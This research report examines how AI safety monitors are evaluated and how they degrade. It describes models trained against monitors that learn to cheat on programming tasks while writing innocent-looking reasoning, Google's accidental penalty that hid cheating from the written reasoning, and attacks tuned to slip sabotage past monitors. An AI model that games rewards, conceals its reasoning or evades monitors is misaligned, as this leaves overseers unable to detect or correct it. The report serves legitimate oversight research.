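Aether warns against trusting any single figure. It trained one model a few dozen times on one task, and many of the error bars are wide. The averages also include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point, so they cover only cases where the penalty failed to prevent cheating. In some cases the monitor used in training degraded less than the held-out ones, which Aether cannot explain. It is fairly confident that degrading a strong text monitor also degrades a weak one. It is also fairly confident that text monitors affect one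 another more than they affect probes, although its averages for training against a probe fit this claim poorly. The researchers could not have predicted before the experiments whether training against a text monitor would help or harm a probe.

Aether therefore recommends that anyone relying on a held-out monitor have some evidence or theoretical reason to expect that it will keep working through the training. Monitors mostly degraded gradually, so checking the held-out ones a few times during a run would give earlier warning than one check at the end. But if a developer keeps stopping and adjusting runs until they pass the held-out monitor, that monitor is no longer held out, because its feedback has started to shape the model.

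### Probes and text monitors in other experiments

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reached a more optimistic conclusion about probes. It trained open models on two tasks, including the same kind of programming problem, with a reward that combined task success with a monitor's verdict. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating. Probes on the models' activations during this reasoning still caught most of the cheats.

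The results may disagree partly because the probes used different activations. Cheating may leave traces in the trained model's own activations that do not appear in its text, and Aether's frozen copy had only the text to work from. The measures also differ. In the Aether run where the probes scored nearly everything as suspicious, their d′ was zero, but they would still have caught most cheats at their old thresholds, so their recall would have been high.

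Whether evasion transfers also depends on the probe's design. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) found that evasion learned against one design largely failed against others.

Spillover can also be beneficial. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems while evading a monitor of its written reasoning. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of these cheats and flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, which gives a d′ of about −0.3. The monitor could no longer distinguish cheats from other solutions, so lowering its threshold would have done no better than flagging at random.

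They then trained the model further without any monitor's feedback. The new reward favored reasoning that helped predict the answer after it, and the training limited how much the answers following a given piece of reasoning could change. On average over five runs, cheating fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats while flagging 3.9% of the other solutions. The monitor's d′ rose to about 1.4. Uncaught cheats fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less.

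When Anwar and colleagues applied the same training to models that had not learned to evade a monitor, both text monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. The training used no feedback from any monitor, so the improvement cannot have come from training the models to suit a particular one. The quality of the evidence in the text seems to affect both kinds of monitor, so training that worsens it could also harm both.

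### Google's accidental penalty

A mistake in the training setup can also let feedback affect the evidence a monitor relies on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper, warned that training can put pressure on a model's written reasoning even when the reward isn't based on it. It added that developers who use a monitor of the reasoning to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks may gradually favour models whose reasoning reveals less, even though the monitor never directly affects the reward.

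Google reported a more direct case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheats that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

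If those features of the solutions track the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were about 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It does not show that hiding the reasoning from a penalty always protects it. In Aether's experiments, training against the weak monitor that saw only answers also helped the model evade the version that read both the reasoning and the answers. However, the answers alone could have misled that version, without any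 change in the reasoning.

### When fooling a weaker monitor fools a stronger one

Training against Aether's weak monitor had only a limited effect on the strong one. But Griffin and colleagues found that attacks tuned mainly on a weaker monitor got past GPT-5.4 about a fifth of the time in one environment. An experiment on language models that grade answers suggests one reason for such differences.

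In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained models to score highly with each small judge. The reference judge scored the resulting models but gave them no feedback during training. The table shows how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test (100 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) and whether models that learned to fool the small judge also fooled the reference judge.

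| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge also fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 4B, reasons but never saw that reasoning | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasons but never saw that reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 14B, gives scores without reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, as above, with the reference judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | No |

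Agreement on the fixed test did not predict transfer. Models trained against the small judge that agreed most with the reference judge did not fool the reference judge, while models trained against a 4B judge with lower agreement did. Transfer depended on whether the small judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Attacks trained against two monitors with similar catch rates on a benchmark may therefore differ greatly in how well they transfer to a third.

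One of the resulting models also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 scored it at 89.6% on a standard creative writing test, above several leading models of the time, but at only 39.1% on harder prompts. Models trained from two other starting points did less well on this test, so transfer also depended on the starting model. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly, so an early check could have missed most of the rise. The degradation Aether saw was more gradual.

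Both monitors in the GPT-5.4 comparison used the same prompt, which could have led them to apply similar criteria. This shared reasoning may help explain the results. But there is no evidence that the weaker monitor had learned from GPT-5.4's reasoning, and several other differences from Aether's design could matter as much.

Aether's cheats were short pieces of code from a small model, and a strong monitor could often recognise them from the code alone, whereas the attacks on GPT-5.4 were long agent runs. Training against one monitor also rewards whatever fools it most easily. If that monitor is weak, the model may learn to exploit a quirk no other monitor shares. The stronger methods used against GPT-5.4 were guided by more than one monitor.

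The size of the gap between the monitors also differed. Aether's weak monitor was much worse than its strong one before training began, while the main development monitor for GPT-5.4 caught nearly all untuned attacks in the environment where transfer was high. The gap was wider in the second environment. Attacks brought over from the first environment mostly failed against GPT-5.4 there, but attacks tuned in the second got past it. A wide gap may therefore make transfer harder without preventing it.

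## Benchmarks built from the failures of particular models

Benchmarks for agent monitors are too new to show how tests built from the failures of particular models age, but language model researchers have been building such tests since at least 2018. These tests were harder for most models, but hardest for the models used to build them and for closely related models.

### Tests that chase the best model

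*SWAG* (2018) introduced a method called adversarial filtering. Each of its 113,000 multiple-choice questions gives a video caption and four possible descriptions of what happens next. The right answer is the video's real next caption, and text generators wrote the wrong ones. To remove questions that a model could answer from giveaways in the wording, the researchers repeatedly split the set at random, trained several models on one part, and replaced the wrong endings that these models easily identified in the other. People then removed any "wrong" endings that seemed realistic.

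Within months, BERT, a language model from Google, had largely solved the test. *HellaSwag* (2019) replaced it by repeating the procedure with stronger models, including BERT-Large as the filter. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, filtered whole tasks in a similar way. Its organisers rejected most of the tasks that researchers submitted in 2019 because BERT already did as well as people on them, according to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). By 2021, newer models had effectively solved all eight tasks that had been hard for BERT.

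Adversarial NLI, released in 2020, tests natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the examples and tried to make a model fail as it answered them. They did this in three rounds, against BERT-Large in the first and a stronger model, RoBERTa-Large, in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers trained the model on the examples from earlier rounds.

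Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a much looser rule to select questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each one four times on five models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to find the failure absurd for such a capable model. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each family built from one of the questions they kept.

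A question can qualify under this rule even if models nearly always answer it correctly. If each of the 20 attempts had an independent 1% chance of error, the question would qualify 18% of the time, and with a 5% chance, 64% of the time. This helps explain how the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all four questions in a family.

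The panel of five contained two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Questions that only OpenAI's models get wrong therefore had fewer chances to be included in the test, which could slightly favour OpenAI's models.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is keeping 432 of the questions private. This makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it doesn't correct a bias that existed before any model took the test. Google is also running a public contest, open until December 15, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If the winning entries go into a new version, it will be built from the failures of a new group of models, much as each round of Adversarial NLI was.

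### Three equal monitors

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 attacks and keeps the 200 that monitor A missed. This proportion is realistic. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports that this test of expert knowledge started with 70,000 questions, of which 13,000 were too difficult for leading models.

Monitors A, B and C each miss 20% of the full 1,000 attacks and flag the same share of harmless examples. B's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with A's, while C's are independent of A's. The formula for correlated misses given earlier gives the number of attacks each monitor catches.

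| Monitor | Of the 200 kept | Of the 800 discarded | Of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (0%) | 800 (100%) | 800 (80%) |
| B | 80 (40%) | 720 (90%) | 800 (80%) |
| C | 160 (80%) | 640 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

On the benchmark, monitor C looks twice as good as B, and A looks useless. On the discarded attacks, the three monitors would have ranked in the opposite order.

Selection can rank a worse monitor above a better one. Monitor D misses half of all attacks, but its errors are independent of A's, so it catches half of the attacks in the benchmark. This places it above B, which misses only a fifth of all attacks.

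Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering partly because a model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the filtering model, even if it doesn't make fewer. The test leaves out the examples that would expose the new errors. They suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding all the data used to pretrain the filtering model. A monitor developer could benefit unintentionally by switching to another company's model.

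The size of the advantage depends on how much the correlations differ. If every other monitor's errors had the same correlation with A's, and none missed more than half of all attacks, the benchmark would rank every monitor except A correctly. It would also widen some differences. A monitor that misses 10% of all attacks, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with A's, would catch 60% of the attacks in the benchmark, compared with 40% for B, so a true difference of 10 points would become 20.

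In practice the correlations differ. The judges in *SynthAVE* made errors that overlapped more within a model family than between families. If monitors' errors were correlated in the same way, a monitor from A's family would catch 38% of the benchmark and an equally good one from another family would catch 53%. A developer could easily mistake that 15-point gap for a difference in quality.

### Testing monitor A again

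A scores zero because of how the experimenter chose the attacks, so the score doesn't measure how good A is. If A's scores vary between readings of the same transcript, its catch rate will rise when the experimenter runs it on the benchmark again, even though the monitor has not changed.

Suppose A always misses 120 of the 1,000 attacks and always catches 720. The other 160 have suspicion scores so close to the threshold that A misses each one half the time. On the first reading, A misses the 120 and about 80 of the borderline attacks, and these 200 become the benchmark. On the second reading, it misses the same 120 but only about 40 of the 80 borderline attacks, so its catch rate on the benchmark rises from 0% to about 20%.

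Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When someone picks out extreme results that were partly due to luck, the next results are usually less extreme. On the second reading, A would also miss about 40 of the borderline attacks it happened to catch the first time. The benchmark excludes those attacks, so it shows only the improvement.

If r is the correlation between A's misses on the two readings, then

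A's catch rate on the second reading = (1 − A's true miss rate) × (1 − r)

In this example r is 0.75, so the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The same formula gives the catch rate of any other monitor as good as A, including B's 40% and C's 80%, with r as the correlation between that monitor's misses and A's first set of misses. Running A again removes the effect of chance misses in the first run, but A remains at a large disadvantage because it usually repeats its own errors more often than other monitors make the same ones.

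A developer who rewrote A's prompt between the two readings might credit the new prompt with all 20 points. Running the old prompt again would reveal the mistake. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Humanity's Last Exam* that small rises from near-zero accuracy on their test are weak evidence of progress.

The less often a monitor repeats its errors, the more its score would recover when it is tested again. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how often errors repeat in models that list or locate things in images. In its object-detection tests, 76% to 99% of the objects a model missed were missing from every repeated answer. In another analysis, comparing two answers from GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing its answer with a different model's exposed 14. If monitors repeat their errors this consistently, a development monitor's score would recover only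 a little, and most of its low score would be due to the selection effect.

### What filtering did to 18 language models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the selection effect directly. They took four existing tests, two of natural language inference and two of common sense, and used each of 18 language models as a filter. For each filter, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations and removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. They trained the tested models separately from the filters, so the tested and filter versions of a model shared only their pretraining and some of the later training data.

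Filtering with a stronger model lowered nearly every model's score. On MNLI, one of the inference tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered it, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The models must therefore share many of their errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found similar overlap on images. It classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and found that on tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% failed for the same reason.

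However, the models' ranking changed with the filter. A model that shared its pretraining with the filter usually fell several places and never rose. This is the handicap described in the three-monitor example, and it affected a fresh copy of the filtering model as well as the copy that did the filtering.

The handicap was even clearer in Adversarial NLI. On the second and third rounds, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored no better than chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance because crowdworkers had written the examples to exploit the errors of another copy of RoBERTa-Large. This evidence is more limited than the filtering results because they tested only two of the models used to collect such examples.

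The handicap does not explain all of the changes in ranking. After strong filtering, the models' scores on the two inference tests were between about 35% and 45%, so a few more right or wrong answers could move a model several places. The rankings held up better on the common-sense tests, where scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to score higher. Two monitors that both miss almost all of a very hard set of attacks are similarly difficult to compare, whichever model families they come from.

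Filtering also selected for questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each inference question, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed on the questions that were left. Some of those questions may have been difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several models might reduce the unfairness to any one model, but it would not solve the problem of disagreement, which occurred with every filter.

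The same would happen with attacks. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 attacks are harmless because the harmful step failed, and every monitor correctly does not flag them. If the experimenter keeps the 200 attacks that an ordinary monitor misses, those 10 will make up 5% of the benchmark and be mislabelled. If an excellent monitor misses only 20, they will make up half of it. People therefore need to check the missed attacks more carefully when the development monitor is better.

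### Hard for a model, but not a test of the skill

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They think a good test should cover the full range of skills a task requires. Filtering for such examples tends to narrow that range by removing whatever the filtering model already does well, even if it is essential.

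In the three-monitor example, the 800 discarded attacks might include every blatant one. A new monitor could then score well on the remaining 200 and still miss blatant sabotage that A always caught, and the benchmark would not show it. C misses 160 of the discarded attacks. A developer who replaced A with C because of its benchmark score would exchange one set of missed attacks for another of the same size.

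Any model that makes errors would score zero on a test made up only of the items it got wrong. A low score on such a test is therefore no evidence that the model is bad at the task in general.

Keeping the easy examples instead would require a much larger test. Bowman and Dahl note that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, yet detecting the smaller change takes about a hundred times as many examples. This would be expensive for agent monitors, because each example is a whole run rather than a sentence. Filtering saves money by focusing the test on cases where monitors differ, so developers are unlikely to give it up.

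Bowman and Dahl still see a use for adversarial testing alongside an ordinary benchmark. They suggest occasional competitions in which people try to find valid examples that defeat each of several systems, and the organisers compare how hard each system was to defeat. Every system then faces examples aimed at its own weaknesses, so the test doesn't put only one of them at a disadvantage. The equivalent for monitors would be to develop adaptive attacks against each monitor with the same effort.

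### Rankings that survive reuse

Fixed tests have a better record than this criticism might suggest. For almost a decade, researchers chose and adjusted image classifiers according to their scores on the same ImageNet photographs, and many suspected that the newest classifiers had become fitted to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this suspicion with 10,000 new photographs from the same source, following the original procedure as closely as possible.

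Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to about five years of progress, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old photographs fell from 83% to 72% and came third on the new ones. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44% and stayed in 64th place. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, and each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since researchers had had the longest time to adapt them to the old images.

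Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they chose only the easiest candidate images, they reproduced the original scores almost exactly. Small decisions about which examples to keep can therefore change every score by 10 points or more without changing the ranking. So a benchmark may rank monitors correctly and still give a poor estimate of their catch rates on other attacks.

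*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) suggests that reuse did so little harm because models make similar errors. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. On the error consistency measure described earlier, that is roughly 0.6, higher than the correlations between language model judges.

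When people try many models on one test, some will score well by luck. But if two models make nearly the same errors, a test that overstates one model's accuracy will overstate the other's by about as much. Testing a thousand similar models therefore gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. A standard calculation that ignores similarity shows that about 257,000 models can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, provided nobody chooses the models in response to earlier scores. Mania and colleagues raised that number about fourfold by accounting for the models' average similarity.

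These results are encouraging for running many monitors on one set of attacks, but they do not cover a set built from the attacks one monitor missed. The ImageNet photographs were not selected from one ranked model's errors. Reusing a test can influence the models, but it affects similar models in much the same way, which limits the damage to their ranking. When one model's errors determine what goes into the test, however, models similar to it are at a disadvantage. The filtering experiments are the closer comparison, and the rankings did change in those.

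### How much of this applies to MonitoringBench

Builders can weaken the selection effect by using several models and a less demanding rule. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), for instance, accepted a question if no more than three of five models answered it correctly. Naming the models also helps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) removed questions that its screening models found too easy but did not name those models, so readers cannot tell whether the ranked models include them or how this affected the ranking.

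MonitoringBench names its three development monitors, and its rule is mild because a tuned attack did not have to get past any of them. Under the strict rule in the three-monitor example, a development monitor would come last however good it was. In MonitoringBench, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first by a wide margin despite being a development monitor, so any distortion was too small to move the best monitor out of first place.

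Opus 4.5 ranked first, but its lead might have been larger if it had been held out, so its rank doesn't show how large the distortion was. GPT-5, another development monitor, gives more reason for concern. On attacks from one source, tuning widened its gap behind the held-out GPT-5.1 Codex from about 10 points to about 30. This may be partly because GPT-5's feedback was used in the tuning and partly because GPT-5 is worse at spotting subtle attacks.

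The ranking below first place is less certain because those monitors have closer scores, and several may be at a disadvantage because a monitor from the same company was used to develop the attacks. An experimenter could test this by rebuilding the benchmark several times from the same pool of untuned attacks, using a different company's monitors for feedback each time, and checking whether the ranking changes.

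## Fixed attack sets scored by newer monitors

The clearest way to see how an attack set ages is to run a newer monitor on the same transcripts and compare it with the old monitor at the same false-positive rate. Few published scores allow this comparison. Some tests reuse an old set's name but not its transcripts, and others report catch rates without matching the monitors' false-positive rates.

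### SHADE-Arena

In June 2025, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues published *SHADE-Arena*, which pairs 17 ordinary tasks, such as booking travel or updating spam filters, with harmful side tasks. They tested several models as monitors on transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agents that most often completed both tasks without alerting a monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best monitor, with an AUROC of 0.87 (guessing would give 0.5), and some of the transcripts it scored were its own.

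If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC converts to d′:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 has a d′ of 1.59. It would have to flag about 23% of harmless transcripts to catch 80% of attacks, which fits the figure of more than 20% that Kutasov and colleagues report. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch only about 23% of attacks, so newer monitors had plenty of room to improve.

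Human readers did worse than the best models. They had an AUROC of 0.65 on a sample of 32 transcripts, despite spending an average of 103 minutes on each. One way to check a tuned attack is to see whether careful people miss it too, but this result weakens that check, because people may overlook evidence in transcripts this long that a model would find.

Nobody seems to have published a newer monitor's score on the original SHADE-Arena transcripts. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reused the environments but ran its own agents in them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, runs a public leaderboard with an entry called SHADE-Arena, but that entry's 308 attacks and 374 harmless transcripts come from a later Scale AI project and include runs by other agents. A score above 0.87 on either set of transcripts would not show that monitors had improved, because the attacks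 changed as well.

Higher scores on other sets are ambiguous too. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) came out four months after SHADE-Arena and has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. A newer monitor might score higher on MALT than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.87 on SHADE-Arena because it is a better monitor or because MALT is easier.

### Harmless transcripts to match MonitoringBench

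In September 2026, a supplement to MonitoringBench paired 550 of its attacks with 550 new harmless transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 produced both sets on the same 116 tasks, and each task appears equally often in both. The supplement reports results for six monitors on all 1,100 transcripts. The table lists the monitors by catch rate, with d′ calculated from the published counts.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False-positive rate | d′ |
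|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% | 1.92 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% | 1.91 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 3.05 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% | 1.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% | 0.38 |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught the most attacks, but it also flagged nearly a third of the harmless transcripts. Kimi K3 has a much higher d′. GPT-5.6 Luna's d′ implies that, with a threshold strict enough to flag only 2.4% of harmless transcripts, it would catch about 48% of attacks, compared with Kimi K3's 85.8%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Flash also swap places when monitors are ranked by d′ instead of by the share of attacks caught.

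Chance is unlikely to explain Kimi K3's lead. The gap of 1.13 in d′ is about seven standard errors, although that figure assumes the attacks are independent, and many MonitoringBench attacks are versions of one another. Unequal spread between the scores on attacks and on harmless work is a more serious concern, because GPT-5.6 Luna's setting was so lax. But the attack scores would have to be about four times as spread out to explain the whole gap.

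The screening of the harmless transcripts may have slightly improved Kimi K3's results. An agent without a harmful side task can still do something it shouldn't, such as using credentials the task never called for. The creators therefore had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate the harmless transcripts, and they replaced the 12 it rated most suspicious. Kimi K3 raised only 13 false alarms. If the 12 discarded transcripts had been kept and Kimi K3 had flagged them all, its false-positive rate would have been about 4.5% and its d′ about 2.8.

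These figures are not directly comparable with the original MonitoringBench results. Kimi K3's d′ implies a catch rate of about 77% at a 1% false-positive rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught roughly 70% of the original benchmark at that rate. But the 550 attacks are only a fifth of the benchmark and may be easier or harder than the rest. MonitoringBench also set its thresholds on different harmless transcripts, which were not matched to the attacks by task, so those thresholds might flag more or less than 1% of the harmless transcripts used here. For the monitors that judge single steps, the 1% applied to actions instead of whole transcripts. A fair comparison would need Opus 4.5's scores on the same 1,100 transcripts.

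### One leaderboard, several sets

Redwood Research's leaderboard, last updated on November 7, 2026, comes closer to that. It runs each monitor on several fixed sets and publishes the suspicion scores for individual transcripts, so anyone can set the same false-positive rate for every monitor and recalculate the catch rates. The last two columns below, calculated from the set sizes, show how much one false alarm adds to the false-positive rate and the standard error of an 80% catch rate if the attacks are independent.

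| Set | Source of the attacks | Harmless | Attacks | One false alarm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashArena | Claude Opus 4.6 | 600 | 600 | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| MonitoringBench | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 550 | 2,644 | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| SHADE-Arena (Scale AI) | Several models | 374 | 308 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| LinuxArena | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 92 | 0.5 points | 4.2 points |
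| ResearchArena | Seven models | 84 | 273 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| SLEIGHT-Bench | People | 37 | 37 | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |

Monitor rankings on these sets could disagree by chance alone. Suppose that in the long run one monitor would catch 90% of attacks like those in SLEIGHT-Bench, and another 80%. On its 37 attacks, the worse monitor would score higher about one time in twelve if their errors were independent. A 1% false-positive rate can't be measured there either, because a single false alarm is 2.7%. Agreement between BashArena and MonitoringBench would be more informative, but both use the same environment and attacks by closely related Claude models, so a monitor that is lenient towards text by Claude would do badly on both.

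ResearchArena's attacks come from several companies' models, so a reader could check whether a monitor's rank depends on which model wrote the attack. Redwood Research also hosts a comparison from the LinuxArena paper, in which twelve monitors scored handmade sabotage transcripts and attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. If the monitors ranked differently on the two sets, differences between tasks could not explain it.

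Redwood Research warns that many LinuxArena tasks have changed since April 2026, so running them again gives different results. The stored transcripts haven't changed, so developers can still run new monitors on them. But if they run a new agent on the current tasks, the resulting catch rate isn't directly comparable with those in the paper.

### What developers report

GovAI knows of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about how they review their internal agents' work after the fact. Anthropic published the flag rates on synthetic attacks mentioned earlier. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which GovAI finds uninformative if employees notice only obvious cases. A monitor could then score 100% on this test and still miss every subtle attack.

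According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI also said that its latest monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, and that this test is easier for the monitor than real work in several respects. The test therefore can't measure any improvement in the next monitor. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* similarly criticises existing monitoring benchmarks in general because current language models have largely solved them. Ordinary language-model monitors struggled on the paper's five new tasks, but only some of these involve anything like misbehaviour. In one, the monitor has to predict when a model will stop reasoning.

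Both companies have used MonitoringBench, so outsiders have at least one test set common to both. Besides tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, OpenAI lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system) and audits of current internal traffic. These audits can reveal behaviour that first appeared after the test sets were assembled.

### Why a newer monitor scores higher

If a newer monitor catches more of an old attack set, the simplest explanation is that it is better at judging what agents do, and there is good evidence that this is often true. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that models with longer time horizons made better monitors. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can usually complete. In the MonitoringBench supplement, too, the small Qwen 3.5 4B could barely tell attacks from harmless work,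 while Kimi K3 separated them well.

A newer monitor may also catch more attacks simply because it flags more often. Yang and colleagues tested two prompts in AutoMonitor-Bench, one asking only for a verdict and one also asking the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it found. On plain safety violations, asking for evidence lowered the miss rate but sharply raised the number of false alarms. A developer who switched to the evidence prompt between releases and looked only at catch rates would see an improvement that came at least partly from a lower threshold for flagging.

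The attacks may also suit the weaknesses of older monitors. Kutasov and colleagues checked that every SHADE-Arena task had at least one attack that their default monitor, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, didn't flag. This selection was mild because they didn't choose the scored transcripts that way, so it should have had little effect on the 0.87. The effect could be larger where attacks were tuned on particular monitors, and a newer monitor may score well just because it lacks those monitors' weaknesses.

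### Exposure in training

Once transcripts are public, a developer may train a monitor on them, either deliberately or because they end up in a large text dataset. There seems to be no direct evidence that this has inflated any commercial monitor's score, but several experiments show the effects of training on such material.

Kutasov and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 70 transcripts from seven of their task pairs. It became noticeably better at spotting attacks on other tasks, approaching or exceeding the performance of more capable OpenAI models, so some of what it learned must have generalized beyond the 70 transcripts.

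*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* tested many combinations of prompt and model on one collection of sabotage transcripts and selected the best. That combination had an AUROC of 99.3% on the same collection and 93.9% on a separate test set, so the share of pairs of misbehaving and benign transcripts that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.7% to 6.1%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the test set contained cheating on programming tasks instead of sabotage.

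Yang and colleagues tested whether training on known misbehaviour helps a monitor detect unseen kinds. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B only on safety and permission violations in code. Its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to 0%, with a 3% false-positive rate. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in code, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is set or graded. Another version, trained on the full dataset, missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. The trained monitor would therefore rank above the untrained one on a benchmark of safety violations but below it on a benchmark of specification gaming.

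Some of those extra misses may have occurred because the monitor flagged examples less readily, rather than because it judged them less well, since training on the full data also reduced its false alarms overall. A third version, trained on examples of flattery and biased reasoning, missed few examples in almost every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless ones.

Training a monitor seems to help much more with new tasks that involve a familiar kind of misbehaviour than with new kinds, which would reconcile these results. GPT-4o was trained on examples of an agent pursuing a harmful side task during ordinary work, and the other SHADE-Arena tasks involved the same kind of misbehaviour. Specification gaming was a different kind from the violations Yang and colleagues trained on. A monitor trained on public attack sets could therefore improve on all of them but gain little against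 misbehaviour that none of them contains.

SHADE-Arena offers one way to look for exposure, because only five of its 17 task pairs are public and researchers have to request the rest. If a newer monitor beat an older one by 15 points on the public tasks and by 5 on the others, some of the extra 10 points would probably come from exposure. With so few tasks, the difference would have to be large to be good evidence of exposure.

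### Giveaways

A monitor can also score well by detecting a difference between the attacks and the harmless transcripts that has nothing to do with harm. In the raw MonitoringBench pairs, one field in the agent's commands always had a different name in the attacks than in the harmless transcripts. A classifier trained on those pairs could have learned only this difference and caught every attack with no false alarms.

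Another clue was that every harmless run ended with the agent formally submitting its work, but only 78% of the attacks did. A rule that flagged any transcript without that step would have caught 22% of the attacks with no false positives, which is better than Qwen 3.5 4B did by reading the transcripts. The supplement uses one name for the field throughout and omits the submission step from all the transcripts. Smaller differences remain. For example, the attacks have more steps on average but less text.

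These clues would not have helped an ordinary prompted monitor much, because it sees one transcript at a time and cannot tell which field name goes with attacks. They matter for classifiers and probes trained on such pairs, and for any language model that saw the labelled transcripts in training. Exposure to the transcripts is therefore a bigger problem when they contain such clues. A simple test is to change the suspected clue without changing the harm, then run the monitor again and check that the scores stay the same.

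### The agents change too

In a fixed attack set, the agent stays the same while the monitors improve. METR found that when monitors could not see an agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent got a side task past the monitor. In a hypothetical case, the agent and monitor both have a time horizon of two hours, so the ratio is 1. If the next monitor has a horizon of four hours, the ratio on the old transcripts drops to one half and the score should rise. But if developers build the next agent from an equally improved model, the ratio in actual use is still 1, and the monitor may miss side tasks as often as before.

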